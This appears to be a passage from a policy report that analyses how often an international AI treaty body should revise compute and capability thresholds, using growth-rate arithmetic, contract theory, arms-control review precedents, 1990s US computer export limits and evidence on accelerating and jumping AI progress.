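The claim that a treaty body should react only mildly to faster growth holds only if harm rises steadily or decisions take effect quickly, and neither is true when a slow treaty deals with an accelerating danger.

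Because harm accelerates, meeting too late is also worse than meeting too early. With c/a at 12, a doubling time of 4 months and no lag, an interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by 72%, while one half as long raises it by 36% (own calculation). Parties unsure which of two intervals is better should therefore pick the shorter one.

### Sessions that end without agreement

These calculations assume that every session produces an updated rule, but existing treaties have fallen far short of that. Of the ten NPT review conferences from 1975 to 2022, only four adopted a full final document by consensus. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely but could not agree on a review of how it had worked. The 2015 conference failed over a plan for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final text because of passages about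 the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

Other treaties have had similar trouble. The 2018 and 2023 reviews of the Chemical Weapons Convention both ended without an agreed final report. In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty but could not agree on the usual article-by-article review.

It is tempting to conclude that sessions which so often fail should be rarer. The arithmetic points the other way. Suppose each session succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened at the last one, and drift keeps growing after a failure. Under the assumption of equal harm for each doubling, the best interval becomes:

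T = √(2cD/h) × √(p/(2 − p))

If p is 0.4, the NPT's rate of full agreement, the second factor is one half. With c/h at 12 and a doubling time of 7 months, the best interval falls from 13 months to 6.5 (own calculation). The parties need more attempts because each failed session leaves the old rule in place for another full interval.

The weak point in the case for frequent sessions is the assumption that each one has a fresh chance of success. The dispute that blocked the 2022 NPT conference arose from a war rather than from the treaty's technical rules, and a repeat six months later would probably have failed for the same reason. Frequent sessions help when negotiators run out of time or a text is badly drafted, but they mostly add cost when two governments are at odds over a war. The parties to an AI treaty could reduce the harm from a deadlock by letting sessions change numerical limits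 by majority vote, so that a quarrel over wording did not leave an old limit in force.

### What the theory of contracts adds

Economists have studied this trade-off in wage contracts. In *On Indexation and Contract Length*, Jo Anna Gray (1978) considered an employer and workers who fix wages in advance because negotiating is costly. While the contract runs, shocks to prices and productivity push the agreed wage away from the right level. The best contract is longer if negotiation costs more and shorter if the shocks are larger.

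Indexing the wage to the price level reduces the damage from inflation, so the parties can leave the contract in force for longer. Gray's reasoning complicates setting a treaty's review interval from a growth rate, because the parties can write predictable change into the rule at the start, and only unpredictable change gives them a reason to meet.

Suppose the parties to a compute limit expect training methods to become 6 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and lower the limit automatically at that rate. If the true rate is 10 times, Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, the limit falls behind by a factor of only 10/6 a year, and the gap doubles in 16 months. With c/h at 12, the square-root rule gives a review interval of 20 months, against 9 months for a fixed limit (own calculation). The interval is longer because how fast the indexed limit goes out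 of date depends on the error in the expected growth rate rather than on the full rate.

In *On the Duration of Agreements*, Milton Harris and Bengt Holmstrom (1987) argue that parties keep to old terms for a while because finding out how conditions have changed is expensive. For AI, METR and Epoch AI already bear part of that expense, since they publish their measurements whether or not a treaty body meets. The parties could check these measurements often at little expense and save negotiation, the costly step, for when the measurements have changed.

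Barbara Koremenos (2001) applied this line of thought to treaties in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In her model, governments sign an agreement without knowing how it will divide the gains between them, and they learn this from experience. The greater this uncertainty, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Renegotiation is less attractive when it costs more or when there is more noise, her term for variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Noise makes it harder to learn how the agreement is working, so negotiators have less information to use in a new round of talks.

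Her main case is the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever because they could not foresee how the treaty would affect their security and their civil nuclear industries. The two sides compromised on a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty. By 1995 the parties had seen how it worked, and they made it permanent.

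A single trial period suits a treaty whose main uncertainties shrink with experience, which may not be true of an AI treaty. The parties would learn within a few years whether inspections work and who bears the cost, so a trial period could settle those questions. It would be little use for determining what a given amount of compute can do, because each new generation of models would make that uncertain again.

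Measurement error sets a lower limit on the interval, just as it does on the tolerance factor. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.3 in three months (own calculation). That is far less than METR's error range for a single recent model, so delegates who met every quarter would find it hard to tell progress from measurement error and might well spend the session arguing about the data.

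### Intervals that states have kept up

Formulas can recommend an interval that no group of governments could keep to, so it helps to look at what they have managed.

| Regime | Full review or assessment | Meetings in between |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Every five years | Preparatory sessions in three of the years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Every five years | Yearly meeting of the parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Every five years | Yearly conference |
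| Montreal Protocol | Expert assessment every four years | Yearly meeting of the parties |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | General assessment every few years | Yearly changes to the control lists |

The NPT's five-year review interval is somewhat flexible. The pandemic delayed the conference planned for 2020 until 2022, and the treaty remained in force. A two-year delay would do more damage to a compute limit, adding almost elevenfold drift at a doubling time of 7 months (own calculation).

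Most of these regimes split the work between a rare, expensive review and a cheaper yearly meeting. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties meet every year and can adjust the phase-out schedules at any meeting without waiting for the next assessment.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest precedent for a list of AI capabilities or chips. Its 42 member states coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses, including computers. Experts review proposed changes during the year, and the members adopt them by consensus each December. They have done this for decades, which suggests that a yearly technical revision is realistic even for a few dozen governments.

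Wassenaar's changes are not legally binding, though, and each state has to put them into its own law. The need for consensus also became a bigger obstacle after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 several members introduced their own controls on items such as quantum computers instead of waiting for the group. Yearly reviews did not keep the list current once one member was willing to block changes.

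No regime in the table carries out a full political review more often than once every four years. The interval of five to ten months that the square-root rule suggests would therefore be realistic only for a light session that changes numbers in a technical annex. Such a session would also be cheaper, and if it cost a quarter as much as a full one, the interval under the square-root rule would be half as long (own calculation).

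Velasco and colleagues recommend a similar split for the AI summits. They compared a yearly summit with continuing online work, a flexible summit about every six months, and a yearly summit with an interim meeting. They chose the last, in which a core group of countries would meet between summits to discuss technical progress and prepare the next one. They say this would create a two-tier system, because countries outside the core group would join late in the process.

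### The calendar of AI diplomacy

Governments already hold AI summits, but no summit can change a binding limit. The first took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The gaps between them grew from about 7 months to 9 and then 12, while most measures of AI progress sped up. Velasco and colleagues argued just before the Paris summit that meeting every six months strained hosts with no permanent secretariat.

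Scientific assessments come out faster. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, appeared in interim form in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. A second full report came out in February 2026. A treaty body could likewise publish short updates every few months and a full assessment once a year.

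In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a 40-member scientific panel that reports once a year. The dialogue is open to every member state, so the burden on small delegations matters more there than at a meeting of a few leading AI countries.

The United States and China have the shortest intervals between sessions. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold the next session by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

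Meetings like these cost little because only two governments take part, and they can use officials and travel already arranged for trade. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Sessions are also easy to cancel. Shortly before the September session, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted a report that the AI discussion would not happen. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it proposed a regular working group and wanted the two sides to announce the date of its next meeting in advance. They could still cancel a meeting with a public date, but someone would have to explain why.

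So far the frequent contact has produced little that a treaty body would call a decision. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two sides had held technical-level talks on AI but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

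Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments can evidently meet every couple of months to exchange views, but it is much less certain that they could revise a binding threshold that often, because each revision would require one of them to accept a limit it might dislike.

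The second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report on the preparations. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as upcoming. If the session took place on the planned date, it came about ten weeks after the first (own calculation).

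## Allowing for uncertainty about future growth

The parties calculate the review interval from existing models, but it applies to the months ahead. Error in the measured past rate is a smaller concern than uncertainty about future growth. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed METR's estimate of the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas researchers disagree about whether growth will now speed up or slow down.

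### The case for faster growth

Growth may speed up because companies use AI to do AI research. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, based partly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress on that index sped up 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

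A change of this size would disrupt most review schedules. With a tolerance factor of 4 and a six-month decision lag, a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 cuts the review interval from eight months to one (own calculation).

METR had doubts about its own estimate. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 may make the later rate look fast by comparison. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the evaluation and has no confidence in this conclusion.

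People who follow AI progress closely did not expect the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The philosopher Toby Ord had expected "a bit of slowdown".

Whether the speed-up will sustain itself is a separate question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. In its model, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still more efficient algorithms. The effect fades unless each round of this process is at least as strong as the last.

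They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. **The return to research**, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Data from Epoch AI suggest that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score.
3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the least certain of the three, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

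The product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of 9% per point.

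Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", although they seem to be getting stronger. They think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which supports their conclusion. However, they use the old estimate of threefold a year for algorithmic progress. If research effort still triples each year but efficiency grows sixfold, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration falls from 15% to 9%, about the effect they observed. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it falls to 7% (own calculation). But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

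The calculation therefore can't settle the matter. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe it as "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". It also doesn't contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, since growth can double without being self-sustaining while companies keep adding chips and staff. The growth rate matters more than its cause when setting a review interval.

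The parties can't count on an early warning either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements later. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast without the number passing 1. A trend fitted to past scores might therefore look steady just before progress accelerates.

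The most dramatic forecasts come from models that also include the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in their simulation becomes infinite within six years. That can't happen in reality, but the result indicates how strongly the feedback loops could reinforce each other before some other limit stopped them.

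If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Fourfold drift then arrives after 7.6 months instead of 8, a minor difference. Over three years, however, drift reaches nearly 4 million-fold, compared with 512-fold at a steady doubling time of 4 months (own calculation). Short intervals protect the parties from much of this uncertainty because growth has little time to change between reviews.

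### The case for slower growth

In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, from early 2026, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Recent gains have come partly from reinforcement learning. Ord thought developers could increase the compute for it about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training, and about tenfold again after that. These increases would sustain progress for a while, but they can't be repeated indefinitely, because each further gain takes a much larger increase in compute. He allows that a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones stop producing gains.

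Ord's main prediction is about 2027 and later, so the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't refute it. His argument also concerns compute, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. If AI can keep finding better methods without much more compute, the slowdown he predicts could be mild.

But it may not be able to. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks, including shortages of compute for experiments and of good data, and the need for human judgement. Politics may also be an obstacle. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

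They also describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work and then progress stalls because the other parts haven't improved. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute falls by about half, doubling efficiency once, and then progress stops until someone improves the other step (own calculation). A treaty body that measured growth during the spurt would set an interval that was too short for the following years.

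AI might also become much better at narrow tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising code, without improving as much at anything else. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is consistent with this. The parties would then need short review intervals for a list of cyber capabilities and could use longer ones for capabilities that improve more slowly.

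Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction of this kind will make progress look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. It argues that AI will become central to AI development, but that the more agents and compute a company devotes to a problem, the more the agents will repeat each other's work. If capability grew by a constant amount each year, each doubling would take longer than the last, and the parties could gradually hold fewer reviews.

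### How the treaty changes the trend

Both sides of this argument are mostly predicting what companies will do without government restrictions. An AI treaty is meant to impose such restrictions, so even an accurate forecast of unrestricted growth might not hold once the treaty took effect.

How much a cap on training runs would slow algorithmic progress depends on how compute and algorithms work together. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If a treaty fixes T, capability still grows as fast as A. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If a treaty caps T at 100 units, capability rises until A also reaches 100 and then stays at 10,000, however good the algorithms become. The true relationship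 is probably somewhere between these two models, since there is some evidence that better methods help large models more than small ones.

A cap could also fail to slow research much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on the final training runs of its models. The rest went on experiments and other work that didn't end up in a product. If a treaty banned only the final runs and the company moved that compute to experiments, it would have about 11% more for them (own calculation). A limit on total compute, or a ban on algorithm research like the one in the MIRI draft, would be more likely to slow progress.

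If the parties set a longer review interval because they expect the treaty to slow research, and it doesn't, drift will exceed the limit they agreed to. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year before the treaty, and they expect the treaty to lengthen its doubling time from 4.6 months to 9.3. With a tolerance factor of 4 and a six-month lag, their review interval rises from 3.3 months to 12.6. If the treaty has no effect on research, drift will reach a factor of 16 before the next rule takes effect, four times the limit (own calculations).

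It is safer to set the first review interval from the pre-treaty rate of progress and lengthen it once measurements show slower growth. But a research ban would make those measurements less reliable, because anyone who broke it would have a reason not to publish. The measured rate would fall whether researchers had stopped working or had only stopped publishing. A treaty body would need evidence from inspections before it treated a fall in published progress as a real slowdown.

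### Planning for a fast case

If the parties are unsure which of two growth rates is correct, averaging the doubling times understates the expected drift. Suppose doubling times of 4 and 7 months are equally likely. After one year, drift would be 8 at the faster rate and 3.3 at the slower one, for a mean of 5.6, compared with 4.5 at the average doubling time of 5.5 months. The gap is much larger after three years, when the mean is 274 and drift at the average doubling time is 93 (own calculations).

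Calculating drift from the average doubling time gives too low a figure because growth is exponential, so the fast case raises drift above that figure by more than the slow case lowers it. The parties should instead calculate the drift in each case and then average the results.

They also have to decide which mistake they would rather make. The table shows the total monthly burden of sessions and outdated rules under three possible plans, using the model of accelerating harm with a six-month lag. The unit is the harm of one month under a rule that is one doubling out of date, and one session counts as 12 units (own calculations).

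| Plan | Review interval | Cost if D is 7 months | Cost if D is 4 months | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For slow growth (D = 7) | 8.6 months | 3.25 | 6.92 | 5.09 |
| For the middle (D = 5.5) | 7.0 months | 3.33 | 6.23 | 4.78 |
| For fast growth (D = 4) | 5.1 months | 3.71 | 5.90 | 4.80 |

If the parties plan for slow growth and growth turns out to be fast, they keep an outdated rule for too long, and their losses are 1.02 units a month higher than necessary. The opposite mistake adds 0.46 units, because they hold sessions that change little.

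If the growth scenarios are equally likely, the plan for fast growth has almost the same average cost as the plan for the middle scenario, and it does better if growth is fast. The average cost is lowest with a review interval of 6.1 months, which is closer to the interval for fast growth than to the one for slow growth.

Guarding against fast growth requires much more frequent reviews when the tolerance is strict. If the parties refuse to let drift exceed 4 in either case, with the same six-month lag, they would have to meet every two months, or six times a year. Planning for the middle growth rate would allow five months between reviews, but drift would then reach 6.7 if growth were fast (own calculations).

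The parties could instead build a margin into the limit. After a year, drift is 2.4 times as large with a doubling time of 4 months as with 7. If the parties divide the initial limit by 2.4, they can keep yearly reviews and be no worse off under fast growth than they would have been under slow growth with the original limit (own calculation). But the lower limit would also ban some training runs that may be harmless, and would do so from the first day.

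Deciding how fast a fast case should be is harder. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Parties that wanted to cover every case with at least a 10% chance would therefore have to plan for a tripling if they accepted the experts' estimate, but not if they accepted the superforecasters'.

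If effective compute grew 15-fold a year and then began doubling three times as often, the doubling time would be about one month. A tolerance factor of 4 would then allow two months in total, including the decision lag (own calculation). No treaty body in the earlier comparison could work that fast, so in a case this extreme, setting the limit with a margin would help more than adding another session.

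### Indexed thresholds

An indexed threshold moves on a schedule agreed in advance, so by Gray's reasoning the parties need to meet only to deal with changes they did not predict.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parties expect algorithmic efficiency to double every 7 months. They write into the treaty that the limit halves every 7 months, which brings it to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP after a year. If they are right, the limit continues to rule out the same capability. If efficiency doubles every 4 months instead, the limit should have fallen to 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP by then, so the treaty's limit is 2.4 times too high (own calculation).

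The error after t months is 2^(t × (1/D − 1/S)), where D is the true doubling time and S is the doubling time in the schedule. For a fixed limit, 1/S is zero. The table shows how long each kind of limit takes to be wrong by a factor of 4, with S at 7 months (own calculations).

| True doubling time | Fixed limit | Indexed limit | Indexed limit is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 5.6 months | too loose |
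| 4 months | 8 months | 18.7 months | too loose |
| 5.5 months | 11 months | 51 months | too loose |
| 7 months | 14 months | never | – |
| 14 months | 28 months | 28 months | too strict |
| No growth | never | 14 months | too strict |

If the true doubling time is 4 months and the lag is six months, indexing lengthens the review interval from 2 months to 12.7 months (own calculation). Yearly reviews could then be enough for a treaty that could not keep up with AI under a fixed limit, even though its schedule was badly wrong.

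Indexing helps much less if growth is far faster than the parties expected. With a true doubling time of 2 months, it gains them only about seven weeks. It does no good if growth is half as fast as they expected, and it does harm if growth stops. Ord's slowdown would make growth slower than expected, and so would a treaty that halted algorithmic progress. If growth stopped, the limit would keep falling and ban training runs that were no more dangerous than before.

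A falling limit also makes inspection harder. After three years of halving every 7 months, the limit would be 35 times lower, and the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would reach it in about three weeks instead of two years (own calculation). The parties would have to lower the permitted cluster size too, which would bring more and more small computing centres under inspection. A schedule therefore needs a floor below which the limit can't fall without a new decision.

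Governments may refuse automatic changes altogether. A minister who signs an indexed limit accepts numbers that will apply years later, when the government may have changed and the technology may look different. Some legislatures would object to laws that tighten without a vote. But refusal is not certain, since governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol's phase-out dates years in advance. Those governments at least knew where the schedule would end, which the parties to an AI treaty would not.

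The best argument for indexing may be that the limit keeps falling when talks deadlock, so governments that want to stop the decline have to persuade the others. With a fixed limit, a deadlock leaves the old number in force while AI improves, which suits any government that prefers weaker controls. Because an indexed limit falls without further agreement, some governments will be less willing to sign.

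### The limits on exporting powerful computers

Governments have already tried to regulate computing power that was growing exponentially. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export high-performance computers, which other countries could use to design weapons. It set the performance limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The history below mostly follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress.

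The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and rose to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers by risk. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in Tier 3, where military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000. The table shows how the civilian limit for Tier 3 changed. The factors and gaps in it are this report's own calculations. From August 2000 the same limit applied to civilian and military buyers.

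| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times | 41 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times | 7 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times | 4 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 12 |

In July 1999, the administration raised the limits, which it had left unchanged for three and a half years, and promised to review them every six months. The next three increases came at roughly that pace, so a government acting alone managed a six-monthly review for about a year and a half. The next increase came about a year later, in January 2002, under a new president.

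Congress had added its own delay through a 1997 law. Companies had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and four departments had ten days to object. The president could raise this notification level, but only six months after sending Congress a report justifying the change. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, their possible military uses and the effect on national security.

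With reviews every six months and a six-month wait, the notification level never caught up. The administration announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999. By the time it took effect, at the start of February 2000, officials were announcing the next increase, to 12,500 MTOPS, which took effect in August. Later in August they announced more changes. The licence limit could move faster. GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress, notes that the increase in that limit to 28,000 MTOPS took effect immediately.

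Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in October 2000. The increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March, about two months later.

Frequent reviews did not ensure that the limits were well justified. In 2000, GAO testified that it could not assess the case for the July 1999 limits. Officials had argued that computers below those limits were too "widely available" to control, but neither law nor regulation defined the term. GAO also found that the administration had never clearly stated which national security interests the limits were meant to protect. In 2002, according to IT World Canada, GAO called that year's increases "not adequately justified" and said the government had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations.

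The officials were in effect following the market. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS reportedly happened because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would reach that level. But lower levels of computing power still had military value. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a computer of 958 MTOPS.

American computer makers lobbied for each increase in the limits, but an AI treaty that limits capability would have to lower its threshold. Few companies would lobby for tighter limits on their own training runs, so a treaty body that relied on industry to propose changes would probably hear too little about the need for them.

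But keeping the old limits was hardly practical. By 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

Comparing the officials' reviews with a fixed schedule suggests that predicting the number was the easier part of their job. From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit doubled every 15 months on average. If officials had indexed it in 1996 to double every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, it would have reached about 109,000 MTOPS by January 2002. The actual limit was 1.7 times as high. If the two had kept diverging at that rate, the gap would have taken 15 years to reach a factor of 4 (own calculations). The comparison favors the schedule because it treats the officials' limits as correct, which GAO doubted.

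The unit, MTOPS, caused more trouble. When the controls began, a high-performance computer was usually a single large machine, and few companies made them. During the 1990s users began to link many ordinary computers into clusters, and each part of a cluster could be legal to export without a licence. MTOPS was also a poor measure of performance, because it depended on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors.

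In a November 1995 Stanford study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded that MTOPS had become a poor basis for the controls. They recommended tying the limits, for the time being, to militarily important applications and recognising that some technologies could not be controlled. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called for an end to the use of MTOPS. Its defenders replied that an imperfect measure was better than none and that everyone at least knew how to use it.

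In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a replacement, adjusted peak performance, which counts calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and is measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). McLoughlin and Fergusson report that critics of a switch to teraflops thought it would only replace one measure of speed with another. CSIS had gone further in 2001, arguing that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter" could adequately measure a system's performance. Wassenaar acted ten years after the Stanford study, and by then the United States had raised the Tier 3 limit five times in a unit that its advisers had told it to abandon.

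## Whether a fixed interval can cope with sudden jumps

The formulas so far treat AI progress as a smooth curve, whether steep or shallow. But a company can release a model far above the curve just after a review stops collecting data. The parties are then bound by a rule meant for weaker models until the next review's change takes effect.

### What counts as a jump

A jump is progress between two reviews that is far above the fitted trend. The parties could quantify "far above" with a method from Epoch AI, which draws a band around the trend in record scores on its capabilities index. If the trend continues, the next model to set a record has a 90% chance of scoring inside the band. A record above the band would count as a jump.

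By this test OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was a jump. It scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend for models without reasoning stood at 134.3 and the top of the band at 139.2. The 8.4 points above the trend equal about 16 months of progress at the old rate. If the parties had agreed to tolerate a rise of half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, those points would have made up 70% of the permitted rise (own calculations). The test isn't very sensitive, though. Three months earlier, o1-mini had scored 4 points above the trend and was still inside the band.

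How the parties need to respond to a jump depends on what kind it is. Suppose they tolerate a fourfold drift, the doubling time is seven months and a decision takes six. They would then hold a review every eight months.

If only one capability, such as hacking, jumps, the average across capabilities barely changes. The parties have to change the list or the tests for that capability but can leave the other rules alone.

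If the overall level jumps, most capabilities improve at once and growth then resumes at the old rate. A sudden doubling raises the drift on the rule's last day from 4 to 8. The next review corrects the number, and eight months remains the right interval.

A lasting change in the growth rate does more damage. If the doubling time halves just after a data cut-off, drift reaches 16 by the rule's last day. Setting a new number in the next rule doesn't solve the problem, because drift will reach 16 again unless the parties also shorten the interval (own calculations).

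Reasoning models seem to have brought both a sudden jump in AI capabilities and faster growth afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines with a one-off jump between them, the second rising two to three times as fast as the first. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't exclude a steady acceleration without a jump. The fourth measure, from coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The comparison was published in April 2026, nineteen months after the first reasoning models came out.

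### Jumps in single capabilities

The most striking recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% in March 2026, according to the paper ARC Prize published with the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calls this a "meaningful step change".

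Some of the rise may come from how ARC Prize and OpenAI ran the test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% on another harness that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% on the second harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

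OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. So some of the ability was there before it showed up in the standard score. A treaty body that switched test harnesses between two reviews could record a jump of 37 points (own calculation) even if the model had not changed.

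OpenAI's ratings of its own models also rose quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. About seven months later, in September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at Critical, the next level up. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

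Crossing a level doesn't prove a jump, because smooth progress also crosses each level on a particular day. At a doubling time of four months, growth over seven months is 3.4-fold (own calculation), and nobody has shown that High and Critical are further apart than that. OpenAI also applied the High rating as a precaution, so the real crossing may have come later and the gap may have been shorter. For a treaty with a list of dangerous capabilities, though, the crossing matters even if growth was smooth. A yearly review held in January would not have covered either rating until the following January.

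Jumps can also happen in skills that few people are watching. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Between the same two models, the score on a coding test rose only from 56.3% to 69.9%. The newspaper notes that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. A treaty body that tested only the skills companies were working on could easily have missed this jump.

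### Why the overall trend looks smoother

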